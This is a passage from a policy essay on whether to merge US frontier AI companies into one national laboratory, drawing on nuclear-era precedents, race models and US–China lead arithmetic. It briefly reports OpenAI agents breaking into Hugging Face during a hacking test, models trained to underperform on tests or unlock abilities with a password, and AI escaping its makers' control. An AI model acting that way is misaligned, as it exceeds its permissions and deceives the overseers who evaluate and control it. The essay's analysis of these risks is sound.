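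The AEC's control of nuclear technology is the closest American precedent for a legal monopoly on a technology, but the AEC had several laboratories from the start. In 1952 it opened a second weapons design laboratory, at Livermore in California, to compete with Los Alamos, even though the government had no domestic rivals. Schneier and Sanders cite the record of American public institutions in spaceflight, telecommunications and nuclear power as a reason to turn AI companies into national laboratories, but in nuclear power, at least, that record is the work of several laboratories and their contractors.

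The 1946 Act that created the government monopoly also ended most cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Partly as a result, the British government started its own programme and tested a weapon in 1952.

Meanwhile the United States had offered to give up its atomic monopoly on certain conditions. The Baruch Plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946, called for an international authority to control all dangerous atomic work and inspect the rest. No country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs in stages as the controls took effect. Soviet negotiators wanted the bombs banned first and refused to give up their veto. Two weeks after Baruch's speech, the US military began testing atomic bombs in the Pacific in front of foreign observers. The Soviet Union abstained when the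 plan came to a vote in December, and the plan soon failed.

Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that rivals will not accept a plan that appears to lock in one country's advantage. Holloway is more pessimistic. He began his research sympathetic to the physicist Niels Bohr, who had wanted to approach Stalin before the bomb was used. But Holloway came to believe that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway. On either view, the precedent is discouraging for those who hope that a single laboratory would win a lead and then negotiate from it.

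The domestic monopoly began to break up in 1954, when civilian nuclear power looked feasible and companies wanted to build plants. A new Atomic Energy Act let them own reactors under licence, though the government kept ownership of the fuel for another ten years and has never given up its monopoly on weapons. The AEC now had to both promote the industry and regulate it. Congress decided that one body should not do both, and abolished the AEC in 1974.

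### What happened to Oppenheimer

In 1949 the AEC's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb. Supporters of the weapon won the argument by warning that the Soviet Union might be ahead, as Holloway explains in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*. The US government had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme until the first Soviet test in 1953.

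That November William Borden, until recently the chief aide to the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The AEC suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, and a three-man board heard the case in the spring of 1954. The charges covered his prewar friendships with communists and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The FBI had been listening to his conversations with his lawyers, who could not see some of the evidence against him. The board found him loyal but recommended, 2–1, against restoring his clearance. The commissioners agreed, 4–1, on June 29, one day before the clearance would have expired. In 2022 the energy secretary annulled their decision because the process had been unfair.

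Oppenheimer was punished for more than his opinion. He had lied to security officers during the war, and the commissioners based their ruling on his character and associations. But the board's majority did hold his conduct over the hydrogen bomb against him, and other government scientists could conclude that giving unwelcome advice was risky. The Soviet programme offers a harsher example. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa complained to Stalin about Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who ran it, and Kapitsa was out of the programme by mid-1946.

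A scientist who lost his clearance in 1954 could return to academic physics, as Oppenheimer did, but could not design weapons anywhere else in the country. Frontier AI researchers can now leave an employer they disagree with and start a competitor, as Anthropic's founders did after disagreements about OpenAI's direction. Under a single laboratory, researchers who disagreed with it would have no other employer in the country for frontier work, and the laboratory would also decide whether they could see that work.

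### The railways and Comsat

The United States has also taken over an existing industry and given it back. In December 1917, with wartime freight piling up in the East, President Woodrow Wilson took control of most of the country's railways. Unlike Truman in the steel dispute, he had authority from an act of Congress. A new federal agency shared out wagons among the lines, cut duplicate passenger trains and ordered standard locomotives. It also raised wages, and federal control cost taxpayers more than $1 billion.

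In March 1918, Congress passed a law that guaranteed the railway owners their average income from the three years before the takeover and required the government to return the lines within 21 months after the peace treaty. The head of the railway agency later asked for five more years of government control, and the unions proposed permanent public ownership. Congress refused both, and the companies got their railways back in March 1920.

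Returning the railways was easier because the companies had survived, their shareholders wanted their property back, and a railway in 1920 was much the same as in 1917. After two years in a merged AI laboratory, the companies' old models would be nearly worthless. Their staff would have built new ones together with public money, so it would be hard to say who owned them. A deadline for returning the companies would need to come with rules about the new models from the first day.

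Congress can create a national monopoly without owning it, as it did with Comsat. A 1962 law chartered the company to run America's share of international satellite communications. It raised $200 million by selling shares, half to the public and half to telephone and telegraph companies. The President appointed only three of its 15 directors. Comsat also represented the United States in Intelsat, the international satellite organisation that some writers take as a model for an international AI project.

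Comsat attracted private money and moved quickly, putting a commercial satellite in orbit by 1965. But its monopoly covered only a service. Other companies built the satellites, and regulators opened the domestic market to competitors in 1972. Appointing three of 15 directors, as the President did at Comsat, would also give a President very little control over a company that could release a dangerous model.

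### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, but she finds one part of the comparison useful. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that may eventually help others to harm millions. Both arrangements place enormous responsibility on one person, although the harm from a released model also depends on what its users do with it. Gibbons's concern about individuals applies even more to a single state laboratory, because the President could then make all the release decisions that several chief executives make now, while keeping sole authority over nuclear weapons.

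Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and she defends the practice. She accepts that the technologies differ greatly, but argues that people can still use the comparison to find ideas about deterrence, warn against past mistakes and make ambitious proposals thinkable. None of these uses requires a close resemblance. Her argument is a good defence of studying the Baruch Plan, but it gives less support to the Commission and Aschenbrenner, who treat the Manhattan Project as a model, because she acknowledges that copying a policy requires a much closer match.

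People who accept the parallel still disagree about what to copy. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) attributes the project's success to talent and steady research funding, both of which a government can provide without merging labs. A writer for Common Dreams finds the parallels striking and concludes that nobody should attempt another such project.

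The first serious obstacle to copying the atomic bomb project is commercial use. The government was the bomb's only customer, but frontier models already have paying users across the economy. A state laboratory would have to serve those users or cut them off, a choice that a secret weapons project never faces. The Atomic Energy Commission faced a mild form of this choice in 1954 and responded by letting companies into nuclear power.

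AI also differs from the atomic bomb project in who owned the industry at the start. In 1942 the government was creating a new industry, and in 1946 Congress gave a commission what the army already held. With AI, the state would have to take working companies from their shareholders, and the railways are a better precedent for that step than the bomb project.

The biggest difference between the bomb and AI may be how easily each can be copied. Soviet spies obtained a bomb design, but their country still needed years to make the plutonium. Someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run them. Defenders of the analogy reply that chips, like uranium, are a scarce physical input that governments can control. This is partly right, but Hatz notes that some of these defenders admit that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that nothing in nuclear history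 corresponds to the release of a trained model's weights.

Finally, the Manhattan Project had a finishing point, which was the successful test of a bomb in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945. No such test exists for AGI, and a frontier model is out of date within months. Nuclear weapons development also continued after that test, with the hydrogen bomb next, which makes the AEC the better comparison. A single AI laboratory would be a permanent institution, and supporters who promise another Manhattan Project should expect to run something more like the AEC for decades.

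The precedents bear on different parts of the proposal:

| Precedent | What it supports | What it does not support | Difference that weakens it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | A state can direct a huge technical effort quickly, through contractors | That one project will be careful, keep its secrets or stop when the rival drops out | It had a clear finishing point and no commercial users |
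| Atomic Energy Commission, from 1947 | Congress can create a legal monopoly under civilian control | That one laboratory is enough, or that a monopoly survives commercial demand | The state already owned the technology |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Governments will discuss radical controls after a shock | That a country with a lead can get its rival to accept its terms | Inspectors can find uranium plants more easily than copied software |
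| Oppenheimer hearing, 1954 | Little; the government could remove an adviser it distrusted | That experts can safely oppose a state programme | Anti-communist fear was at its height |
| Railway control, 1917–20 | A takeover can be temporary if Congress sets terms early | That public operation saves money | Railways can be handed back intact; models go out of date and can be copied |
| Comsat, from 1962 | A chartered company can hold a national monopoly with private money | That a few public directors give the state control | It sold communications, which carried far less risk of catastrophe |

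## Whether it would end the race between companies

A company that holds back a model for more work risks losing customers to whoever releases next. Google faced this risk in the summer of 2026, when its flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, missed the June release date its chief executive had announced. By early September, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026), Google's best available model ranked tenth on a closely watched performance index, and Meta's chief AI officer was publicly mocking the company.

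A single laboratory would have no domestic competitors pushing it to release models quickly. If its director held a model back for six months, no domestic competitor could take its users or its researchers, and the model would still be the country's best when it came out. Supporters conclude that a merger would remove a strong reason to cut safety work. The laboratory would still face competition from China, but that is a race between states.

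### How competition lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gives the best-known account of this pressure, a small mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is set by chance between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins, and only its safety level affects the outcome. If the winner chose 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working well and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

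A team that drops every precaution gains exactly one point. Skill usually decides the race when *µ* is large, but when *µ* is close to 0 the outcome depends mostly on how much caution each team gives up.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its hostility. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

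This example has three teams, full hostility (*e* = 1) and *µ* = 2, numbers chosen only for illustration. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each team settles on a safety level of two-thirds, which leaves a one-in-three chance of disaster. If one team then cuts its safety by 0.03, its chance of winning rises by 0.015. The value of winning exceeds the value of losing by 2/3, so the team gains 0.01. But it already had a one-in-three chance of winning, and its AI would now be 0.03 more likely to cause a disaster, so it also loses 0.01. The gain and the loss cancel out, so the team has no reason to change its safety level.

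The general results depend on what the teams know. Here *n* is the number of teams, *x* is a team's capability, *d* is the capability gap between the leader and the runner-up, and *k* = *en* − *e* + 1.

| What teams know | Safety level (at most 1) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | *µ*/(*en*) | 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or 0 if *µ* ≥ *en* |
| Only their own | *x*/*k* | 1 − *µn*/((*n*+1)*k*) if *µ* < *k*; otherwise *k*ⁿ/((*n*+1)*µ*ⁿ) |
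| Everyone's | *d*/*e*, for the leader | 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n*+1)) if *µ* < *e*; otherwise add (*µ*−*e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n*+1)*µ*ⁿ) |

With *µ* = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Hostility | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |

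More teams and more hostility between them both raise the risk. Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that the risk also rises when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to move faster, and a leader that sees a rival close behind gives up safety to stay ahead.

Adding a team can also lower the risk. With hostility at one half, *µ* at 4 and each team knowing only its own capability, the risk falls from about 4.7% with two teams to 3.1% with three. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against two others than against one.

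The formulas apply only to two or more teams. A lone team has nobody to outscore, so it would choose complete safety and the chance of disaster would be zero. This result assumes that any team can have complete safety if it accepts a lower score, so it doesn't prove that a single laboratory would be safe. Nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI completely safe, and a laboratory with all the time it wanted could still get it wrong.

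### How well the assumptions fit AI companies

The basic trade-off is realistic because safety research and capability research use the same chips. Companies also have partial information about one another, since public rankings compare released models but the strongest models inside each company are secret.

So far, AI development does not look much like a race with a single finishing line. Google was tenth on one index in early September and had the third-best model on it eleven weeks later, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). A company that can recover that fast loses less from a delay than it would in such a race. This could change if AI takes over more of the work of building AI, because a small lead might then grow by itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks AI has begun taking over this work,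 and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this was the main reason progress had been drastically faster since about the summer.

The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster is also unrealistic, since a company in fourth place can release a dangerous model too. Real companies choose again with every model, so they can respond to what their rivals did last time.

### What newer race models change

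Three economic models from 2026 drop some of these assumptions. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety, and spend a larger share on speed as more companies join. Once there are enough companies, they race even though they expect AGI to do more harm than good, because a company that stayed out would still be hit by any catastrophe and would lose its chance to win.

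Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues find that mergers can help in some conditions. A cautious public project that competes with private companies can also help, because its rivals would behave more cautiously too, according to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026).

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how competition affects the period between AI that automates the engineering of AI systems and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a disaster at any company ruins them all. Two competing companies take about 28 months to get through this period, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Three take 18 months, with a 75% chance, and four or five take about 15 months, with an 81% chance. If the three companies all had to follow one rule that maximised their joint profits, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe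 would fall to 6%.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario, so they are not evidence about real danger. The gap between competition and a common rule matters more, and it remains when he starts from 25%. The rule then lowers the risk to about 4%. In his main case, most of the pressure for speed comes from competition for customers, and the rest comes from each company counting only a third of the danger it adds.

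With only one company in Gan's main equation, both pressures disappear and the company chooses the same slow pace as under the common rule. In his model, the benefit therefore comes from making a single decision about speed, which either a merger or a binding rule for several companies could provide. If just one of the three companies voluntarily slows to the common pace, the others cut their research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the industry gets about a quarter of the rule's benefit.

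In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful about companies left to themselves. Their model has two companies that can speed up or pause at any time, while knowledge about safety advances steadily. Danger arises when the leading company's capability gets ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is high enough, the leader pauses out of self-interest until knowledge about safety catches up. If the danger is low, both companies race. At levels in between, either outcome is possible.

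In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a company can build a lead in secret before its rival can respond. Armstrong and his colleagues reached the opposite conclusion because the teams in their model choose only once. Companies release AI models every few weeks, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to present conditions. It gives governments a reason to make companies disclose what they have built.

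*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a game in which two people choose between safe and unsafe work in each round. An unsafe choice brings 50% more progress but raises the risk that the player who finishes ahead suffers a setback, according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). Players who had fallen behind chose unsafe work more often, and players also reacted to what their opponent had just done. This is only a game, but it suggests that the company in third place needs watching at least as closely as the leader.

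### Competition that rewards safety

Competition can also push companies towards safety. Researchers at Forethought expect rivals to examine one another's systems, to publish safety research to look responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. Telling the difference is hard, however. A business will notice if an AI agent deletes its files, but it cannot see a tendency that appears only in rare circumstances. Competition therefore rewards the kinds of safety that customers can observe, which mostly excludes protection against the worst risks.

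Amodei has long hoped for what he calls a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. In September 2026 he concluded that this was not enough and that companies also had to slow capability growth. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to employees', whatever its rivals did, but said that limits on speed would require industry-wide coordination and government help. His call for common limits is good evidence that competition alone is too weak, because he is a leading advocate of competing on safety.

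Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the Anthropic chief's call for an AI slowdown within days, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. Karpf (2026) was less convinced, pointing out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The leading company usually loses the least from a general slowdown.

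The companies' conduct afterwards was mixed. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, also backed slowing down, yet by November 18 Google DeepMind had released four models in seven weeks. That pace is weaker evidence of recklessness than it looks, because part of this race was about price. The fourth model, Gemini 4 Neon, scored one point higher than the third and cost about 17% less per task. Amodei also did not propose that companies stop releasing models. The number of releases shows that companies are competing for customers. Judging whether safety has suffered would require knowing how much time and staff they devote to testing.

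Rival companies cooperate on some safety research. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published on December 3, presents a method for measuring what makes particular traits, including unwanted ones, more common when developers train a model with rewards. Four of its seven authors work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The other three come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a safety research group. Apollo has also announced a pilot with OpenAI as a step towards embedded evaluators, similar to what Amodei had promised for Anthropic. Competition may have encouraged OpenAI to follow, but so may government pressure for outside audits.

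A company gives up little by sharing a method for studying training, because the method does not give a rival a better product to sell. Holding back a model for three months while a rival sells its own would be much harder, and the research paper doesn't show whether a company would do it. Still, companies can share research methods without merging. A single laboratory could put all seven authors in one building, but it would have less reason to let anyone else read their work.

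### Fewer attempts and fewer checks

Another argument for a single laboratory, separate from speed, is that any developer that builds very capable AI might make a fatal mistake, so fewer developers would mean fewer chances of one. If each of three developers has a hypothetical, independent 5% chance of making such a mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, compared with 5% for a single developer.

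But the chances are not independent, because companies use similar methods and hire from the same pool of researchers, so they tend to miss the same problems. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If all three developers would make the same mistake, having three adds nothing to the 5%. The true figure is between 5% and 14%.

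Risk may also depend more on the number of large experiments than on the number of companies. A single laboratory with everyone's chips could run as many large experiments as three companies did, and each new model would be another chance to fail. When Gan assigns each company a fixed risk of its own, total risk still rises as the number of companies grows from one to five. But he assumes that each company brings its own computing power, whereas a merger would move the existing chips into one organisation.

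The main reply is that a single laboratory's mistakes would have no outside check. Forethought's researchers point out that fewer people elsewhere would have both the skill and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. After the Hugging Face break-in, the head of a competing company publicly cited it to argue for inspectors at every frontier developer. A state laboratory could classify a similar incident, and outside experts might never hear of it.

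With the same invented numbers, rivals' scrutiny would have to prevent about two-thirds of fatal mistakes for three developers to be as safe as one unchecked laboratory. If it prevented half, each developer would have a 2.5% chance of a fatal mistake and the total would be about 7%, still worse than the single laboratory. If the developers' mistakes are closely linked, scrutiny would have to prevent a much smaller share. The argument from the number of attempts is therefore strongest if companies fail for different reasons and cannot see one another's problems, but neither condition seems quite true at present.

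### How the race could move inside

Teams within one organisation also compete. Google's Gemini team and its cloud business used to "desperately fight" over computing power, according to SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking*, although both answer to the same chief executive. The cloud business sells computing to customers, so this was a conflict between researchers and other users of the chips. A state laboratory would have the same conflict, since the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and civilian users would want the same chips as its researchers. It would also have rivalry between research teams, and might create it deliberately, as the Atomic Energy Commission did when it opened Livermore to compete with Los Alamos.

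Rivalry between teams in one laboratory should be easier to stop than rivalry between companies, because a director can order both teams to wait. But the director might prefer the faster results that rivalry brings. A President who had promised a breakthrough before an election could also create a deadline, even if the laboratory had no competitors.

The way the laboratory distributes its chips would show most clearly whether the race had continued. If the team with the best test scores gets the next large training run, and a team that reports a safety problem loses its turn, the researchers have the same incentives the companies had. Inspectors should also check whether teams hide results from one another, and whether a team that is behind skips more tests, as the players' behavior in the experiment might lead them to expect.

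The government could judge whether a merger had ended the race by measuring the time between the end of a model's training and its first use, and how often safety reviewers delay a model without being overruled. After the merger, the country would have no other frontier developer to compare with, so the government would have to collect the same figures from the private companies before merging them.

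## What it would do to the race between states

A single American laboratory would still have Chinese rivals, and each month of delay would give them a month to catch up. The larger the American lead, the longer the laboratory could wait without being overtaken.

Suppose the United States is nine months ahead of China. A single American laboratory could stop training for almost that long to do safety work and still stay ahead, provided China did not speed up. If companies are competing and the best one is only two months ahead of its nearest American rival, it can pause for only two months before losing its place. A binding pause for every American company would also make the full nine months usable, so a merger needs some further benefit to justify it. Supporters often claim that it would also lengthen the lead.

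### The arithmetic of a lead

In this invented example, the United States is 24 months from some threshold, such as AI that can do all AI research by itself, and China is 33 months away. Dividing the remaining months by a country's new relative speed gives its new time to arrival. If the United States works 20% faster, it arrives in 24 ÷ 1.2 = 20 months.

| Change in speed | US arrives (months) | China arrives (months) | Lead (months) |
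|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 33 | 9 |
| US 20% faster, China 10% faster | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Both 20% faster | 20 | 27.5 | 7.5 |
| US 10% slower, China unchanged | 26.7 | 33 | 6.3 |
| Both twice as fast | 12 | 16.5 | 4.5 |

If both countries speed up by the same percentage, the lead shrinks, because the country behind has more work left and so saves more months. If the United States speeds up by 20%, China has to speed up by only about 14% to keep the lead at nine months.

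China's arrival date matters as much as the lead because it is roughly the deadline for making such AI safe. After that date, a second government can build it whatever the first one decides. In the second row, the lead grows by a month, but the deadline comes three months earlier. A merger that sped up both countries could therefore lengthen the lead and still leave less time to make the AI safe. Only something that slows China, such as limits on chip sales, would move the deadline back.

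### What pooled computing power would add

In July 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, published *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025). Berg and Ho assumed a national project in which the government would spend up to $244 billion a year, the same share of national output as the Apollo moon programme at its peak, and would bring together most of the country's AI chips. They estimated that by the end of 2027 the project could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed and about two years ahead of the trend.

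The chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought the planned gas plants could supply this. They were less sure that anyone could scale up a training run so quickly, because developers have to do experiments and trial runs first, some of which must happen one after another.

Private companies already spend so much on data centres that public money would add less than seemed likely in 2025. Pooling computing power would still help. Berg and Ho estimated that a merger would give one organisation four to five times the computing power of the largest existing project. The largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, so this increase equalled about a year of growth.

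A year's growth in computing power produces less than a year of progress in AI, however, because much of the progress comes from better algorithms, the methods used to train and run models. *My picture of the present in AI* puts their share at perhaps 60% to 80%. If that is right, computing power and data supply the other 20% to 40%, and a year's growth in computing power is worth at most about two and a half to five months of overall progress. The laboratory would also gain this only once, because it could not pool the same chips again.

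More recent evidence also favours algorithms. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published some of the company's training figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That is less than a two-thousandth of the training run that Berg and Ho imagined, and less than their estimate for Grok 3, a model from early 2025. Anthropic's largest models may have used more. Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the same point but added that computing power remains an important foundation of AI research, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

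The independent evaluator METR reached a compatible result in November, after its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a speed-up of 1.9 times on Anthropic's index of test scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and of 1.4 times across all developers. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training computing power had not caused it.

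Outsiders cannot check this fully. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, a merger would bring a further gain, since researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would learn one another's methods on the first day.

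There are two reasons to think pooled chips would be worth more than five months. First, AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a laboratory with more chips could run more of these systems. Second, some algorithms help more as training runs grow. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example in which one method multiplies the efficiency of a small training run by 1.1 and that of a run 100,000 times larger by four. A company that could not afford the larger run would get little from the method.

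### What the laboratory would lose

A merger would also disrupt work. If it took four months to move staff, combine incompatible software and settle who was in charge, the delay could use up most of the gain from pooling. Some researchers would leave because they disliked secrecy, military work or government pay, and some foreign researchers would not get a security clearance. Losing these people would still hurt, since METR found that AI could not yet make very important contributions to the central parts of model training without people, although Anthropic's staff saw early signs that it was starting to.

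Slower approvals would do more damage than a single delay because the lost time keeps growing. In the example, a lasting 10% slowdown means the United States reaches the threshold 2.7 months later, which is about as much as the low estimate of what pooling would add.

The loss of competing ideas is harder to measure in months. In Kaplan's data, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better than its o3 model at the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. But o3, which OpenAI had trained much more heavily to reason through problems, scored 149 on Anthropic's index, against 137 for GPT-4.5. The two results come from different test settings, so the exact gap means little. Still, a national laboratory that had used all its chips for the first stage in 2024 would have chosen the weaker method. One organisation can pursue both methods, as OpenAI did, but a director with a deadline may not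 want to.

On this evidence, a government should not count on a longer lead. Pooling chips and secrets would probably give the laboratory a one-time gain of some months, which bureaucracy could erase within two or three years. This estimate does not yet include anything China might do in response.

### Nobody knows exactly how long the lead is

A director can use only as much of a lead as he is confident he has. If the best estimate is nine months but the true figure could be three, a careful director will pause for three at most.

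In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt frontier AI, list the difficulties of measuring a state's lead. A developer can train a model to do badly on tests, or to show its full ability only when given a password. Analysts can count chips, but a new algorithm may make the count misleading. Unreleased models are another problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's acceleration is clear only when its internal models are included. A Chinese analyst who relied on public American models would therefore have underestimated American progress, and an American analyst could make the same mistake about China.

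A secret laboratory would make this worse for China, which now learns a good deal from the products, papers and price lists of American companies. If these stopped appearing, cautious officials in Beijing would have to assume that the laboratory was further ahead than it really was.

### The argument that racing defeats itself

Aschenbrenner wants a lead because he expects superintelligence to give its first owner military dominance. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this premise for the sake of argument and conclude that it is a reason not to race.

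The argument's first premise is that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to the first state that built it. This would be true only if progress were so sudden that rivals could not keep up, and if the AI could stop a nuclear power from retaliating. The second premise is that governments understand this advantage and care most about their own survival. If the Chinese government did not understand it, the United States would have nobody to race against.

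They derive three dangers from these premises:

- **War.** A nuclear-armed rival would regard the project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, and hope to keep the war limited.
- **Loss of control.** AI that could defeat every army would be just as dangerous to its makers if it escaped their control. The sudden progress in the first premise would also leave them very little time to learn how to control it.
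- **Concentrated power.** The few people in charge of such AI would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country too.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid the danger of war. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but that contradicts the second premise. The United States might hide its progress, but satellites and energy use would probably reveal it. Or China might believe that it could still win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to use for safety work. Better security does not solve the problem, because China keeps up if its spies can get in and has more reason to attack if they cannot.

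The two governments therefore face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table, read in the usual order, swaps the 2 and the 0, but their text describes this version.) If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. Inspections would not have to be perfect to provide that much confidence.

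The weak point is the value of 2 for winning alone. A leader who thinks his country can win safely will set it far higher. At 12, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides race although both would prefer that neither did. Donald Trump seems close to this view. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported him saying in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins". The same day he said the disasters that critics warn about would not happen. A government can thus grasp AI's military value without believing in its dangers, but the second premise requires it to understand both.

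The first premise is also uncertain. METR measured a doubling of speed at one company, which is a large change but not yet enough to leave a nuclear power defenceless. If progress stays gradual, China can keep up well enough to deter an attack. States then have less to gain from racing and less reason to start a war over it.

Events since 2024 have weakened Katzke and Futerman's case for inspections. They expected inspectors to recognise a superintelligence project by its enormous data centres, but warned in a footnote that much smaller training runs would make control harder. Kaplan's figures point in that direction. A LessWrong commenter (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) called the figures "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power.

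Even if every step holds, this is an argument against racing, not against having one laboratory. It is a serious objection to Aschenbrenner's plan but has much less force against a laboratory whose government wants to slow down. Barnett and Scher note that a halt would be easier to organise with fewer developers.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

A rival could also interfere without starting a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argued that a state that tried to dominate AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, by methods ranging from hacking a training run to bombing a data centre. The paper was written by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. It called this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and suggested that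 the threat of sabotage could be enough to deter states from trying to dominate AI.

China may already have some of the means. *America's Superintelligence Project* describes frontier research in the United States as vulnerable to Chinese sabotage as well as espionage. But Barnett and Scher doubt that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace for long. For the threat to work, each side must be able to see what the other is doing and interfere with it. Laboratories must therefore be secure enough to keep dangerous models from terrorists, but not so secure that a foreign government can't get in. That narrow range could disappear as training methods change.

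A government would also have no obvious moment to act, because a training run that crosses a dangerous threshold looks much like the one before it, whereas a nuclear test is unmistakable. The government could strike too early, at a harmless model, or wait too long. States have bombed nuclear sites before, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

A single laboratory would upset this kind of deterrence in two ways. Its better security would make it harder to watch and hack, which might leave physical attack as the rival's main option. It would also be a more attractive target if its chips were in one place, because one successful attack could stop the whole national effort. The government could spread the chips over several sites, but it would then have more buildings and staff to protect.

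### What games and scenarios add

Katzke and Futerman cite a war game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which players raced to build very powerful AI. Players who fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The game's designers explain that, without a treaty, a state may see a rival's use of such AI as a threat to its own existence.

Scenarios differ on which country starts the race. In Situational Awareness, the Chinese government has probably launched a "formidable" effort before Washington begins its own project, so the American project is a response. In Barnett and Scher's scenario of a US National Project, the American government moves first by taking control of domestic development and trying to stop other countries from advancing. This alarms China into racing or threatening sabotage.

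Barnett and Scher then list seven ways the project could fail, roughly in the order in which they would arise. The lead proves too small, dangerous capabilities spread, or war breaks out. If the project survives these, progress may stall for lack of chips or ideas, or the AI may turn out not to share its makers' aims. Even AI that works as intended may not overcome nuclear deterrence, and the government may abuse its power or be unable to use it. They also rate the risks of four possible futures:

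| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
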